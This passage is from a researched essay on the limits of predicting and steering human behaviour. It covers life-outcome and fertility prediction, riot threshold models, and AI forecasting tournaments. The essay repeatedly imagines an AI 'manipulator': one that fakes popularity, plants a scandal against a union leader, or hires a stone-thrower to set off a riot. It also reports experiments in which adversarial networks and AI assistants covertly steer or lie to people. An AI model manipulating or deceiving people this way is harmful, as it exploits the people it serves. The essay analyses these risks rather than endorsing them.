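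These explanations have the same weakness as Hume's toothache, because the researchers found them after they knew the grades. Other children lose a father and still do well. But Lundberg and colleagues also looked for a few extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall, and found none, because different things had mattered in different families.

### Who will have a child

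Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) went further in *Births are difficult to predict* by estimating how accurate a prediction could possibly be. They ran a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the contest used a survey about health, personality, relationships and plans for children, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used government registers covering about 6 million people, with up to 26 years of records on their income, jobs, education, housing and relatives.

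| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 of a model using only stated plans for children | not available | 0.64 |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Share of new parents the best model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

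The best models scored three times as high as the demographic models, but this exaggerates the improvement. The demographic models predicted a birth only when its probability was above 50%, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave them the best F1. A more informative comparison is with a model that used only whether and when people intended to have children. It scored 0.64, and 62% of the models submitted for the survey did no better.

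The survey's advantage over the registers is partly due to the higher share of parents in its sample, since F1 tends to be higher when an outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, only slightly better than the register model. When they tested both models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors. Asking roughly a thousand people about their plans therefore worked at least as well as using decades of official records on millions of people whose plans were not recorded.

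### The limit set by biology

To estimate the highest possible score, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which they knew everything that mattered except chance. Each simulated woman had the age, partnership status and plans of a real woman in the survey. She also had a random monthly chance of conceiving, which declined with age, and a random age at which she would become infertile, both based on medical research. Women who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried every month, and whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth depended on chance. The only other births resulted from failed contraception among women with partners.

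They then trained a statistical model to predict the simulated births from age, partnership and plans. Only these factors and chance affected the births, so the model's F1 estimated the ceiling. If contraceptive failure caused only 1% of births, the ceiling was 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it caused all unplanned births, which are about 17% of Dutch births, the ceilings were 0.86 and 0.88.

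Chance affects couples with low fertility the most. A couple who start trying at the beginning of the three years must conceive within about 27 months to have a child before the end. If they have a 20% chance of conceiving each month, their risk of failing is 0.2% (0.8^27). If they have a 5% chance, the risk is 25%. Medical tests could identify some couples with low fertility in advance, so part of what the simulation treats as chance comes from missing data.

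Other parts of the simulation make the ceiling too high. It assumes that people never change their plans, that couples agree and stay together, and that they start trying to conceive immediately. In real life, people split up, lose jobs or decide to wait. Sivak and colleagues think the real ceiling is probably lower, but nobody has measured how much lower.

The gap between the best model and the ceiling thus reflects missing data, weaknesses in the models and chance events that the simulation left out. To close it, the survey model would have to identify between 83% and 99% of new parents instead of 66%, without more false alarms. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the survey test had only 395 people. The best model's true score could plausibly be from 0.68 to 0.83, and the lower estimate of the ceiling could be as low as 0.81.

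More people or a different algorithm would probably not have helped much. The best register model improved little once it had about 100,000 people to learn from. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents, and averaging their predictions didn't help. A language model that read people's records as text scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method that combines many decision trees. For the people they could link, Sivak and colleagues did raise the survey model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 by combining the two kinds of data. The teams worked in 2024, so the contest doesn't show what the much stronger language models of 2026 could do with the same records.

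### Hundreds of outcomes at once

Grades and births might be unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues returned to the Fragile Families data in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (preprint, October 2026) and predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, from how often the teenager ate breakfast to the household's income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and chose the best without using the test cases.

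The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly, such as whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with one that used a single variable. The chosen models improved R-squared by a median of 0.01. Height seemed to be an exception, with an improvement of about 0.3, but a model that used only the child's sex and height at age 9 did almost as well as the best one.

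Some of the low accuracy must be due to teenagers and parents answering inconsistently. Composite scores, which average out some of this noise, were easier to predict than other outcomes, but their median R-squared was still only 0.06. The sample was also small, because Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the families (2,121) and are keeping the rest for a final test. They used standard methods, so newer AI models might do better.

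### Results that look better for prediction

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the pages that 58,000 volunteers had "liked" on Facebook to predict their personal traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. The figure was 88% for a gay man and a straight man, but only 60% for someone whose parents had separated and someone whose parents had stayed together. In a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, a computer's personality judgements based on people's Likes correlated at 0.56 with their own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' judgements.

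This was early evidence that ordinary online behaviour reveals private facts, which could help a manipulator decide whom to approach and how. But the models inferred what people were already like, and most of the volunteers could have said which party they supported. Inferring that a bus driver votes Democrat is much easier than predicting whether he will still have that job in six years.

Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues published life2vec in 2023. It treats a life as a language model treats a sentence, with events such as a diagnosis, a pay rise or a house move in place of words. The researchers trained it on Danish registers covering about 6 million people and had it predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It did better than the other methods they tried and, according to news reports, was right 78% of the time.

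The news reports described a test group in which half the people had died, a far higher share than in reality. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people die within four years, and that the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It will correctly predict about 16 deaths and wrongly predict about 216, so only about one in 15 of the people it picks out will die. That could still be useful to an insurer, but not to someone whose plan depends on a particular person dying. A version of life2vec also entered the Dutch birth contest and scored 0.57, but it lacked the medical records available in Denmark.

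The strongest evidence for long-range prediction comes from Wolfram (2025), *Large language models predict cognition and education*. In 1969, researchers following British children born in one week of 1958 asked them to imagine they were 25 and write about their lives. Wolfram used a language model to turn 10,511 of these essays, averaging about 250 words, into lists of numbers. He used these, along with measures of vocabulary, spelling and grammar, to predict how much education the writers had completed by age 33.

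| What the model used | R-squared for education by age 33 |
|---|---|
| Parents' education | 0.12 |
| Genetic data | 0.19 |
| Childhood essay | 0.26 |
| Teachers' assessments at age 11 | 0.29 |
| Essay, teachers' assessments and genetic data | 0.38 |

An R-squared of 0.38 over 22 years is about twice what the Fragile Families teams achieved for grades over six years, so new kinds of data can capture information that ordinary surveys miss. When Wolfram used only family background, as a typical sociological model would, he got 0.18 to 0.19. But even with an R-squared of 0.38, the typical error is only 21% smaller than it would be if he predicted the average for everyone. Replacing the language model with a newer one made hardly any difference.

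The school system may also partly explain the British result. Many of these children took an exam at about age 11 that decided whether they went to an academic secondary school. When an institution sorts people by ability early and rarely moves them afterwards, their later education is easier to predict from what they could do as children. Completed education also reflects many years of schooling, so a bad term affects it less than it affects one year's grades.

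### Whether richer sensing would close the gap

More data can mean more people or more facts about each person. Adding people reduces learning error, but it doesn't explain why people who look identical in the data have different outcomes. Adding facts can explain those differences, but it also gives a model more patterns to learn. If all 12,942 variables in the Fragile Families data were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2^12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A superintelligence might get round this problem by knowing in advance which facts matter, as a good doctor does with symptoms. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that human experts have such knowledge about lives, but that doesn't show it is impossible to acquire.

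Closer monitoring would probably recover much of the missing data. A microphone in Hennessey's home would have picked up the fights with her mother, and phone records might have shown how much Lola's neighbour helped. In the Dutch contest, the most valuable missing information was what people intended, which an AI could often learn by reading their messages or asking them. Wearables have so far been poor at detecting feelings in daily life and would add less unless they improve. As with simulated persons, access to what people say may matter more than extra intelligence.

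The death of Bella's father is harder to classify. If he had an undetected heart condition, a scan when she was nine might have shown that he was at risk, and the prediction failed for lack of data about him. If a stranger drove through a red light, a predictor would have needed to know six years ahead that the stranger and Bella's father would reach the same junction at the same moment. Sensors on Bella's family could not have supplied that information, and monitoring the stranger as well would hardly have helped, because a few seconds' delay on either journey would have prevented the crash.

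Continuous sensing would help mainly by reducing how far ahead the AI had to predict. An AI monitoring the family would learn of the death the same day and could then predict Bella's next school report much better than anyone could have when she was nine. This would help with feedback control, but not with a plan that depended on where particular people would be in six years.

A manipulator could avoid some of these failures by choosing whom to rely on. The best survey model in the Dutch contest missed a third of new parents, but 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did have one. Predictions like these could work well for a manipulator who needed a few future parents and didn't care which, but one who needed to predict a particular colonel or judge couldn't switch to someone more predictable.

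## Forecasting elections, unrest and other collective events

A manipulator that does not depend on any particular person may need to predict only a total, such as how many drivers will vote for a strike. As with the coin-tossing voters, random differences between people largely cancel out. If 10,000 drivers each independently have a 50% chance of supporting the strike, the standard deviation of the share in favour is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

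Real elections are harder to predict, partly because polls often err in the same direction. In 2018 Houshmand Shirani-Mehr, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of American state-level campaigns with the results of the 608 elections. The polls typically missed by about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what their stated margins of error implied. Polls of the same election tended to share an error of about 2 points, perhaps because they all reached too few supporters of one party. An AI that could read most voters' private messages might remove some of this shared error, but not the part caused by people changing their minds late.

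Voters also influence one another. If each person waits to see how many others act first, a difference too small to measure can decide whether a crowd acts.

### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a small change in one person can determine whether a riot spreads. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join.

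The two crowds have average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, and no survey could tell them apart. Yet a reporter would probably describe the first as a mob and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them.

Because the model contains no chance, a forecaster who knew everyone's threshold exactly could predict both outcomes. Even small errors would make the forecast unreliable. If each person in the first crowd had an independent 1% chance of being one step more cautious than measured, everyone would riot only 37% of the time (0.99^100). The forecaster would also need to know more than people's motives. Granovetter defined a threshold as the point at which the benefits of joining seem to a person to outweigh the drawbacks, so a threshold can change when it starts to rain, when the police arrive or when a friend goes home. The forecaster would need to know all of that too,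 and who could see whom.

Few real crowds have thresholds spaced so neatly, but Granovetter found similar jumps with more realistic distributions. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about 6 people in 100 riot, but just above 12.2, nearly everyone does. An error of a few units in measuring the standard deviation could therefore make the prediction wrong if the measured value were 12, but not if it were 8 or 16.

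A manipulator could set off the crowd that stops at one rioter by hiring a single stone-thrower. That would bring the number to two, and everyone else would then join in. The manipulator could try this without knowing anyone's threshold, but it couldn't be sure the stone would have any effect. An opponent could stop the crowd in which everyone riots just as easily, because calming one of the early rioters would keep the rest from joining.

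### Revolutions as surprises

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise people, most fully in *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Many people under a repressive government pretend to support it, which Kuran called preference falsification. Each will oppose it openly only once enough others do, because protest is safer in a large crowd. They can't see how many neighbours feel the same way, so a government that most people hate can look secure to its rulers, to foreign experts and to the people who are about to overthrow it.

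In a survey Kuran cited, pollsters asked East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall opened whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had surprised them completely.

Surveillance by an AI could reveal much of the hidden discontent. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million people, but could not save the government. An AI that read every message and listened in every home would learn far more than the informants did, at least until people noticed and became more careful about what they said.

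A superintelligence would have more trouble detecting people's thresholds for joining a protest. A woman who hates the government may never have considered whether she would march if a fifth of her town were already marching. As with the students and their bets, there may be no answer to detect until she faces the choice, although people like her in other towns might provide a clue. Monitoring citizens would also miss many of the accidents that set events off. On 9 November 1989 Günter Schabowski, a poorly briefed party spokesman, told reporters that East Germans could travel abroad immediately. Crowds went to the border crossings, and that night the guards let them through. An AI that had measured everyone's discontent that January might have predicted that the government would fall within a few years, but not that a muddled press conference would open the Wall that evening.

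Nobody measured East Germans' thresholds beforehand, so Kuran's theory could explain a revolution or the lack of one equally well. It gives a plausible reason why forecasters failed, but doesn't show how well they could have done with better data.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Historians can't rerun 1989 to see whether it would turn out differently, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a similar test with pop music. In their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

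The hits differed across the eight worlds, so a song's success depended on more than its appeal. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among people who couldn't see the download counts, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. When the researchers made popularity more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

The songs' appeal, measured by the choices of people who saw no counts, still affected how well they did. The best songs rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well. But Watts later wrote that a song in the top five for appeal had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a given world.

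Knowing the songs and the kind of audience was therefore not enough to predict the hits. But each world contained different people who arrived in a different order, so someone who knew every listener's taste and the exact order of arrival might have done much better.

In a later experiment with more than 12,000 people, Salganik and Watts reversed a ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many of the false hits became more popular, but the best songs gradually recovered, and people downloaded less music overall. A manipulator could thus make something popular by faking its popularity, but would find it harder to keep people from what they preferred.

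Travis Martin, Jake Hofman, Watts and colleagues looked for the limit on a much larger scale in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016). They tried to predict how widely posts on Twitter would spread, using detailed data about the users, what they had posted and how far their earlier posts had spread. Their best model explained less than half of the variance, and most of its predictive power came from the user's past success.

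A simulation of posts spreading through an artificial network like Twitter's tested whether better data would improve predictions. Predictions were much more accurate only if all the posts were about equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. A little uncertainty about this brought accuracy back down to roughly the level achieved with real posts. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how posts spread, but it is one of the few attempts to distinguish errors caused by missing data from errors that no data could remove when predicting a collective event.

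It is much easier to predict how far a post will spread once it has started spreading. In 2014 Justin Cheng, Lada Adamic and colleagues studied Facebook photos that people had already reshared five times, and predicted with almost 80% accuracy whether the number of reshares would double, compared with 50% for guessing. A manipulator could publish a thousand posts and promote the ones that start to spread. It would not have to know in advance which posts would succeed, but it would have less control over which of its messages people saw.

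### Why new wars are harder to foresee than old ones

If 30 of 200 countries are at war, and over the next year three of those wars end and three begin in other countries, a rule that predicts no change will be right for 97% of the countries. But it will miss the new wars, which are the cases that matter most, just as the rule that every employee will stay in their job misses the people who leave.

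In 2022, Samuel Bazzi, Christopher Blattman and colleagues tried to predict local violence in Colombia and Indonesia using two decades of unusually detailed records of violence and hundreds of other facts about each place. Their machine-learning models reliably identified the places that were violent year after year, but were poor at predicting a year ahead where violence would break out or get worse.

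Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call outbreaks in peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. Recent violence is the best guide to whether violence will continue, but it can't help where there hasn't been any. In a 2022 paper, they reduced more than 4 million newspaper articles to a small number of topics and used changes in those topics to predict conflict. This gave some warning of outbreaks that a country's history of violence couldn't, although most of the warnings for peaceful countries were false alarms. Håvard Hegre and colleagues, who run the early-warning system VIEWS, have since moved away from single-number predictions. Their 2023/24 challenge asked teams for the probability of every possible death toll, because a single number wouldn't show a small chance of catastrophic escalation.

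The political scientist Erik Gartzke gave a theoretical reason for these failures in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so if they agreed on how it would end, each would usually do better to accept a similar settlement without fighting. Wars then happen mostly when the sides disagree about something that at least one of them can't see, such as how long the other is willing to fight. An outside observer working from public facts can't see it either. A superintelligence with access to both governments' secrets could remove this obstacle, and could perhaps start or prevent a war by choosing which secrets to reveal. It would still face Granovetter's problem in civil unrest, where there may be no leader whose plans it could read.

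### AI in forecasting tournaments

Language models now compete against people at predicting public events. They are usually compared with superforecasters, a small group who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments that the American government funded in the 2010s.

Early claims that AI matched superforecasters were unreliable. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which models had seen the answers. Some test questions were about events that happened before a model's training data ended, and some web searches returned articles written after the event. More trustworthy tests use only questions that nobody can answer yet. In one such test in summer 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The best model scored 0.122, about the same as the median forecast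 of ordinary members of the public (0.121).

That test was ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It has two types of question. Dataset questions are about regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. Market questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events, and more often require judgement about something that has never happened.

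In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. AI had caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system was also ahead of the median superforecaster on market questions.

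"Indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute admits that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

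The market questions also have a problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price and they can score well just by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results on market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it by more than luck could explain after so many comparisons. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecaster median. Their similar scores may therefore mainly reflect that both kept the market's forecast when changing it would have made it worse.

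Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI with people who are forecasting at the same time. From January to April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions it also gave to AI systems, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. All the questions had answers by May. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one, did the same for the ten best AI systems, and compared the two teams' scores. A team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a difference of −20 means the AI team gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

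| AI team's score minus professionals' score | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numbers | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| All questions | −20.0 | −1.3 |

The overall gap in 2026 could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4. The figures for each type of question are less certain, since only nine questions were multiple choice. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team tended to win by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every AI system.

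On 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to people who hadn't been on board. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. The system was also leading a newer, AI-only Metaculus contest at the time.

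The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and its questions look at most four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares results like this to exhibition matches. It attributes AI's success mainly to research rather than superior judgement. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take the writer a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

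### Whether people are already near the limit

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events. None of these results contradicts that prediction. The closest test is the Metaculus comparison of teams, which the professionals narrowly won, though many of its questions weren't about geopolitics.

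But the results also don't support their explanation, which is that human forecasters are already close to the limit set by irreducible error. If they are, AI scores should level off at about the human level, whereas if there is still much room to improve, AI should pass people and keep improving. Results can't distinguish these possibilities until AI catches up, which it did only this year. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, and the spring results suggest this could happen sooner.

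Daniel Reeves, who thinks forecasting is near its limit, cites a 2010 study he wrote with Sharad Goel and others, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on films' box-office takings. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in his Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make their games hard to predict, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. The best forecasts in the sports data beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04 on the Brier scale, while Metaculus professionals, who mostly forecast geopolitics, beat it by 0.13.

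Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He made rough guesses at the highest score an AI could reach by assuming that its lead over the best people will match the gains from various earlier advances, such as that of chess programs over grandmasters. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, the best possible AI would, by his guesses, give it between 54% and 62% on average.

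These figures are lower than the share of questions the AI would get right. If its probabilities were well calibrated, an AI that gave the true outcome an average probability of 62% could pick the right side of such questions up to about 75% of the time. With an average of 54%, it could do so up to about 64% of the time. That accuracy could make a trader very rich, but it is far too low for a plan that needs many correct forecasts in a row. A careful manipulator would avoid relying on events this uncertain if it had the choice.

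AI forecasts are already much cheaper than human ones, even if they never become more accurate. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A manipulator with such a system could check thousands of assumptions every day, which no human team could do.

### What would happen if

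Forecasting tournaments mostly test how well people or AI systems predict what will happen. A manipulator needs a different skill, which is predicting what will happen if it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but believe AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

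Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who acts on it. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that if the leader of a striking drivers' union resigns, the strike will probably fail. This may be true only because leaders tend to resign when a strike is already collapsing. If the AI forced a popular leader out with a false scandal, the drivers might become more determined. The AI would have to separate the effect of the resignation itself from the effects of the conditions that usually accompany it.

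Prediction markets can't settle such questions, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome differs. Success in a game with fixed rules would be only weak evidence that AI could predict real societies, but failure would be a reason to doubt it.

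Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, so skill extends the range. Nobody has yet had time to check whether today's AI systems can forecast several years ahead. These systems also rely heavily on how often similar things have happened. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this reliance may be why both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. A superintelligence that was rapidly changing a society would have the same difficulty.

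To learn the short-term effects of a message, a superintelligence could send it to some people chosen at random, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups did. This would be simpler than forecasting the effects.

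## Experiments in steering people's choices and opinions

Researchers have run many randomised experiments on steering people's choices in simple games, their opinions and their donations. In some, a machine used predictions of each person's next move to decide what to show them. In others, an AI simply talked to people.

### Steering with a model of the player

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested directly whether a model that predicts people's choices can be used to steer them. They began by training a neural network, the learner model, to imitate people playing a simple game. The learner model summarizes a player's game so far in a short list of numbers, called its internal state. After each round, it updates this state and gives a probability for each possible next move. Training raised the probabilities it gave to the moves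 people had chosen, as Centaur's training later did.

They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the learner model. The adversary controlled what the player would see or win next, and it scored points whenever the learner model did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than human volunteers could have provided.

Finally, Dezfouli and colleagues replaced the simulated player with real people. In two of the three games, they fed each person's moves into the learner model during play, so its internal state reflected that person's history. The adversary used this state to choose what to do next.

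In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to steer people towards one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so it couldn't make the target pay more often. The researchers trained the learner model on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. The learner model had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so real people were somewhat harder to steer than simulated ones.

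The adversary worked mostly by hiding rewards. It rewarded the target until the player was choosing it regularly, then placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some players tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

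The second game tested self-control. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for each one except the "no-go" shape, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary controlled only the timing of the no-go shapes and received no information about how each player was doing. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the no-go shapes near the end, when people make more mistakes.

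In the third game, players received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary then chose how much to return. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to gain players' trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid random amounts, but that program is easy to beat because it gives back about half the money. Another version was designed to make both sides' earnings equal, and it left a smaller gap than the random program.

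The stakes were tiny, and the adversary controlled everything the players saw. In a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but thought its implications could be "quite staggering".

### How much the predictions contributed

This method depended on having the right model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates how good each option is from the rewards it has received. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the model of human players to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for humans got Q-learning to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

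However, a method without a trained model has steered people about as well. Dan and Loewenstein introduced the game with two squares in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), where they launched a contest to find out whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. The winning entry was a rule of thumb that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem wrote by hand, assuming that people like regularity. They describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). As long as a player kept choosing the target square, it paid out in a steady rhythm, with gaps that slowly grew longer. If the player tried the other square, the rhythm stopped, and it restarted only after the player had returned to the target for a while.

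This rule got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as Dezfouli's adversary did, though with different people. It beat every other entry in a contest with 3,521 participants. The rule was a form of feedback control because it reacted to what players did, but its only assumption about them was a general liking for patterns. Being steered cost the players a little money. Those who divided their choices roughly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6, a difference of about three cents.

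Steering people is harder outside such games. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as making organ donation the default. The estimated average effect, after allowing for unpublished failures, was 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

Some players also resist the adversary. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 analysis of the two-square and no-go games, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted a much smaller network whose workings they could inspect. They used it to find where a player's preference would settle if an option kept giving no reward. Normally the preference settled slightly against the option, equivalent to choosing it about 44% of the time. Under the adversary it settled in favor of the option, equivalent to choosing it about 75% of the time. They take this to mean that the adversary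 had changed how people respond to rewards in general, not just pushed them from one move to the next.

They also report that 36% of players resisted the adversary, and that players' starting points correlated at −0.60 with their susceptibility. That correlation is far stronger than most predictions about individuals achieve. But if they measured susceptibility as the change from the starting point, some of the correlation would arise automatically, because a player whose starting point was measured too low by chance would also seem to have changed more.

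### Assistants that mislead

People increasingly make decisions with an AI's advice, which gives a manipulator more ways to influence them. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed the reasons given for an AI's advice but not the advice itself. Their participants judged, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would commit another crime. The AI gave them its own answer and a chart of how much each fact about the person had counted towards it.

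Li and Yin trained a small network on 272 people's decisions, and it predicted new decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy. They then altered charts explaining an AI's answers until the network predicted the decision they wanted, such as guessing a high income for men and a low one for women. Each altered chart still had to support the AI's actual answer. People who saw these charts made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, though on only one of two fairness measures in each. They rated the charts as just as clear, useful and trustworthy as unaltered ones. When the researchers used the same technique to encourage good decisions, people's accuracy improved in three tasks.

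A behaviour model that was wrong about a quarter of the time was good enough to move people's average decisions. Li and Yin did not test charts altered by hand with the same aim, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model added.

Manipulation becomes harder when people find out afterwards whether the advice was right. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. Each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. It then used a model of how the students' trust would change to decide when to lie. When it lied, it backed the student with the best record so far, if that student was wrong.

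The teams' scores fell, as they probably would have with any assistant that began giving more wrong answers. But the students also gave the assistant fewer points as they saw it fail, so each lie left it with less influence for the next one. It would be easier for an AI to mislead people repeatedly where they can't check its answers.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether AI assistants could steer the choices of 233 participants. Participants considered imaginary problems, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. One assistant was designed to help, another to secretly promote a harmful option, and a third to do the same with a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

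| Share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option | Money problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Assistant with a hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Assistant with a hidden aim and a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's summary gives a smaller gap for money problems: 62.3% for the assistant with the hidden aim and 35.8% for the helpful one. On either set of figures, the manipulative assistant had a large effect, and the psychological tactics added nothing. The list of tactics may have made the manipulation more obvious. On money problems, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the one without it. Most participants still called both assistants helpful.

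Nobody in this trial spent money, and a person choosing an imaginary product has little reason to compare prices or read reviews. The participants probably also assumed that an assistant in a university study was on their side. Many users of commercial chatbots could reasonably assume the same, so the results may reflect misplaced trust more than the AI's skill.

### Altered images

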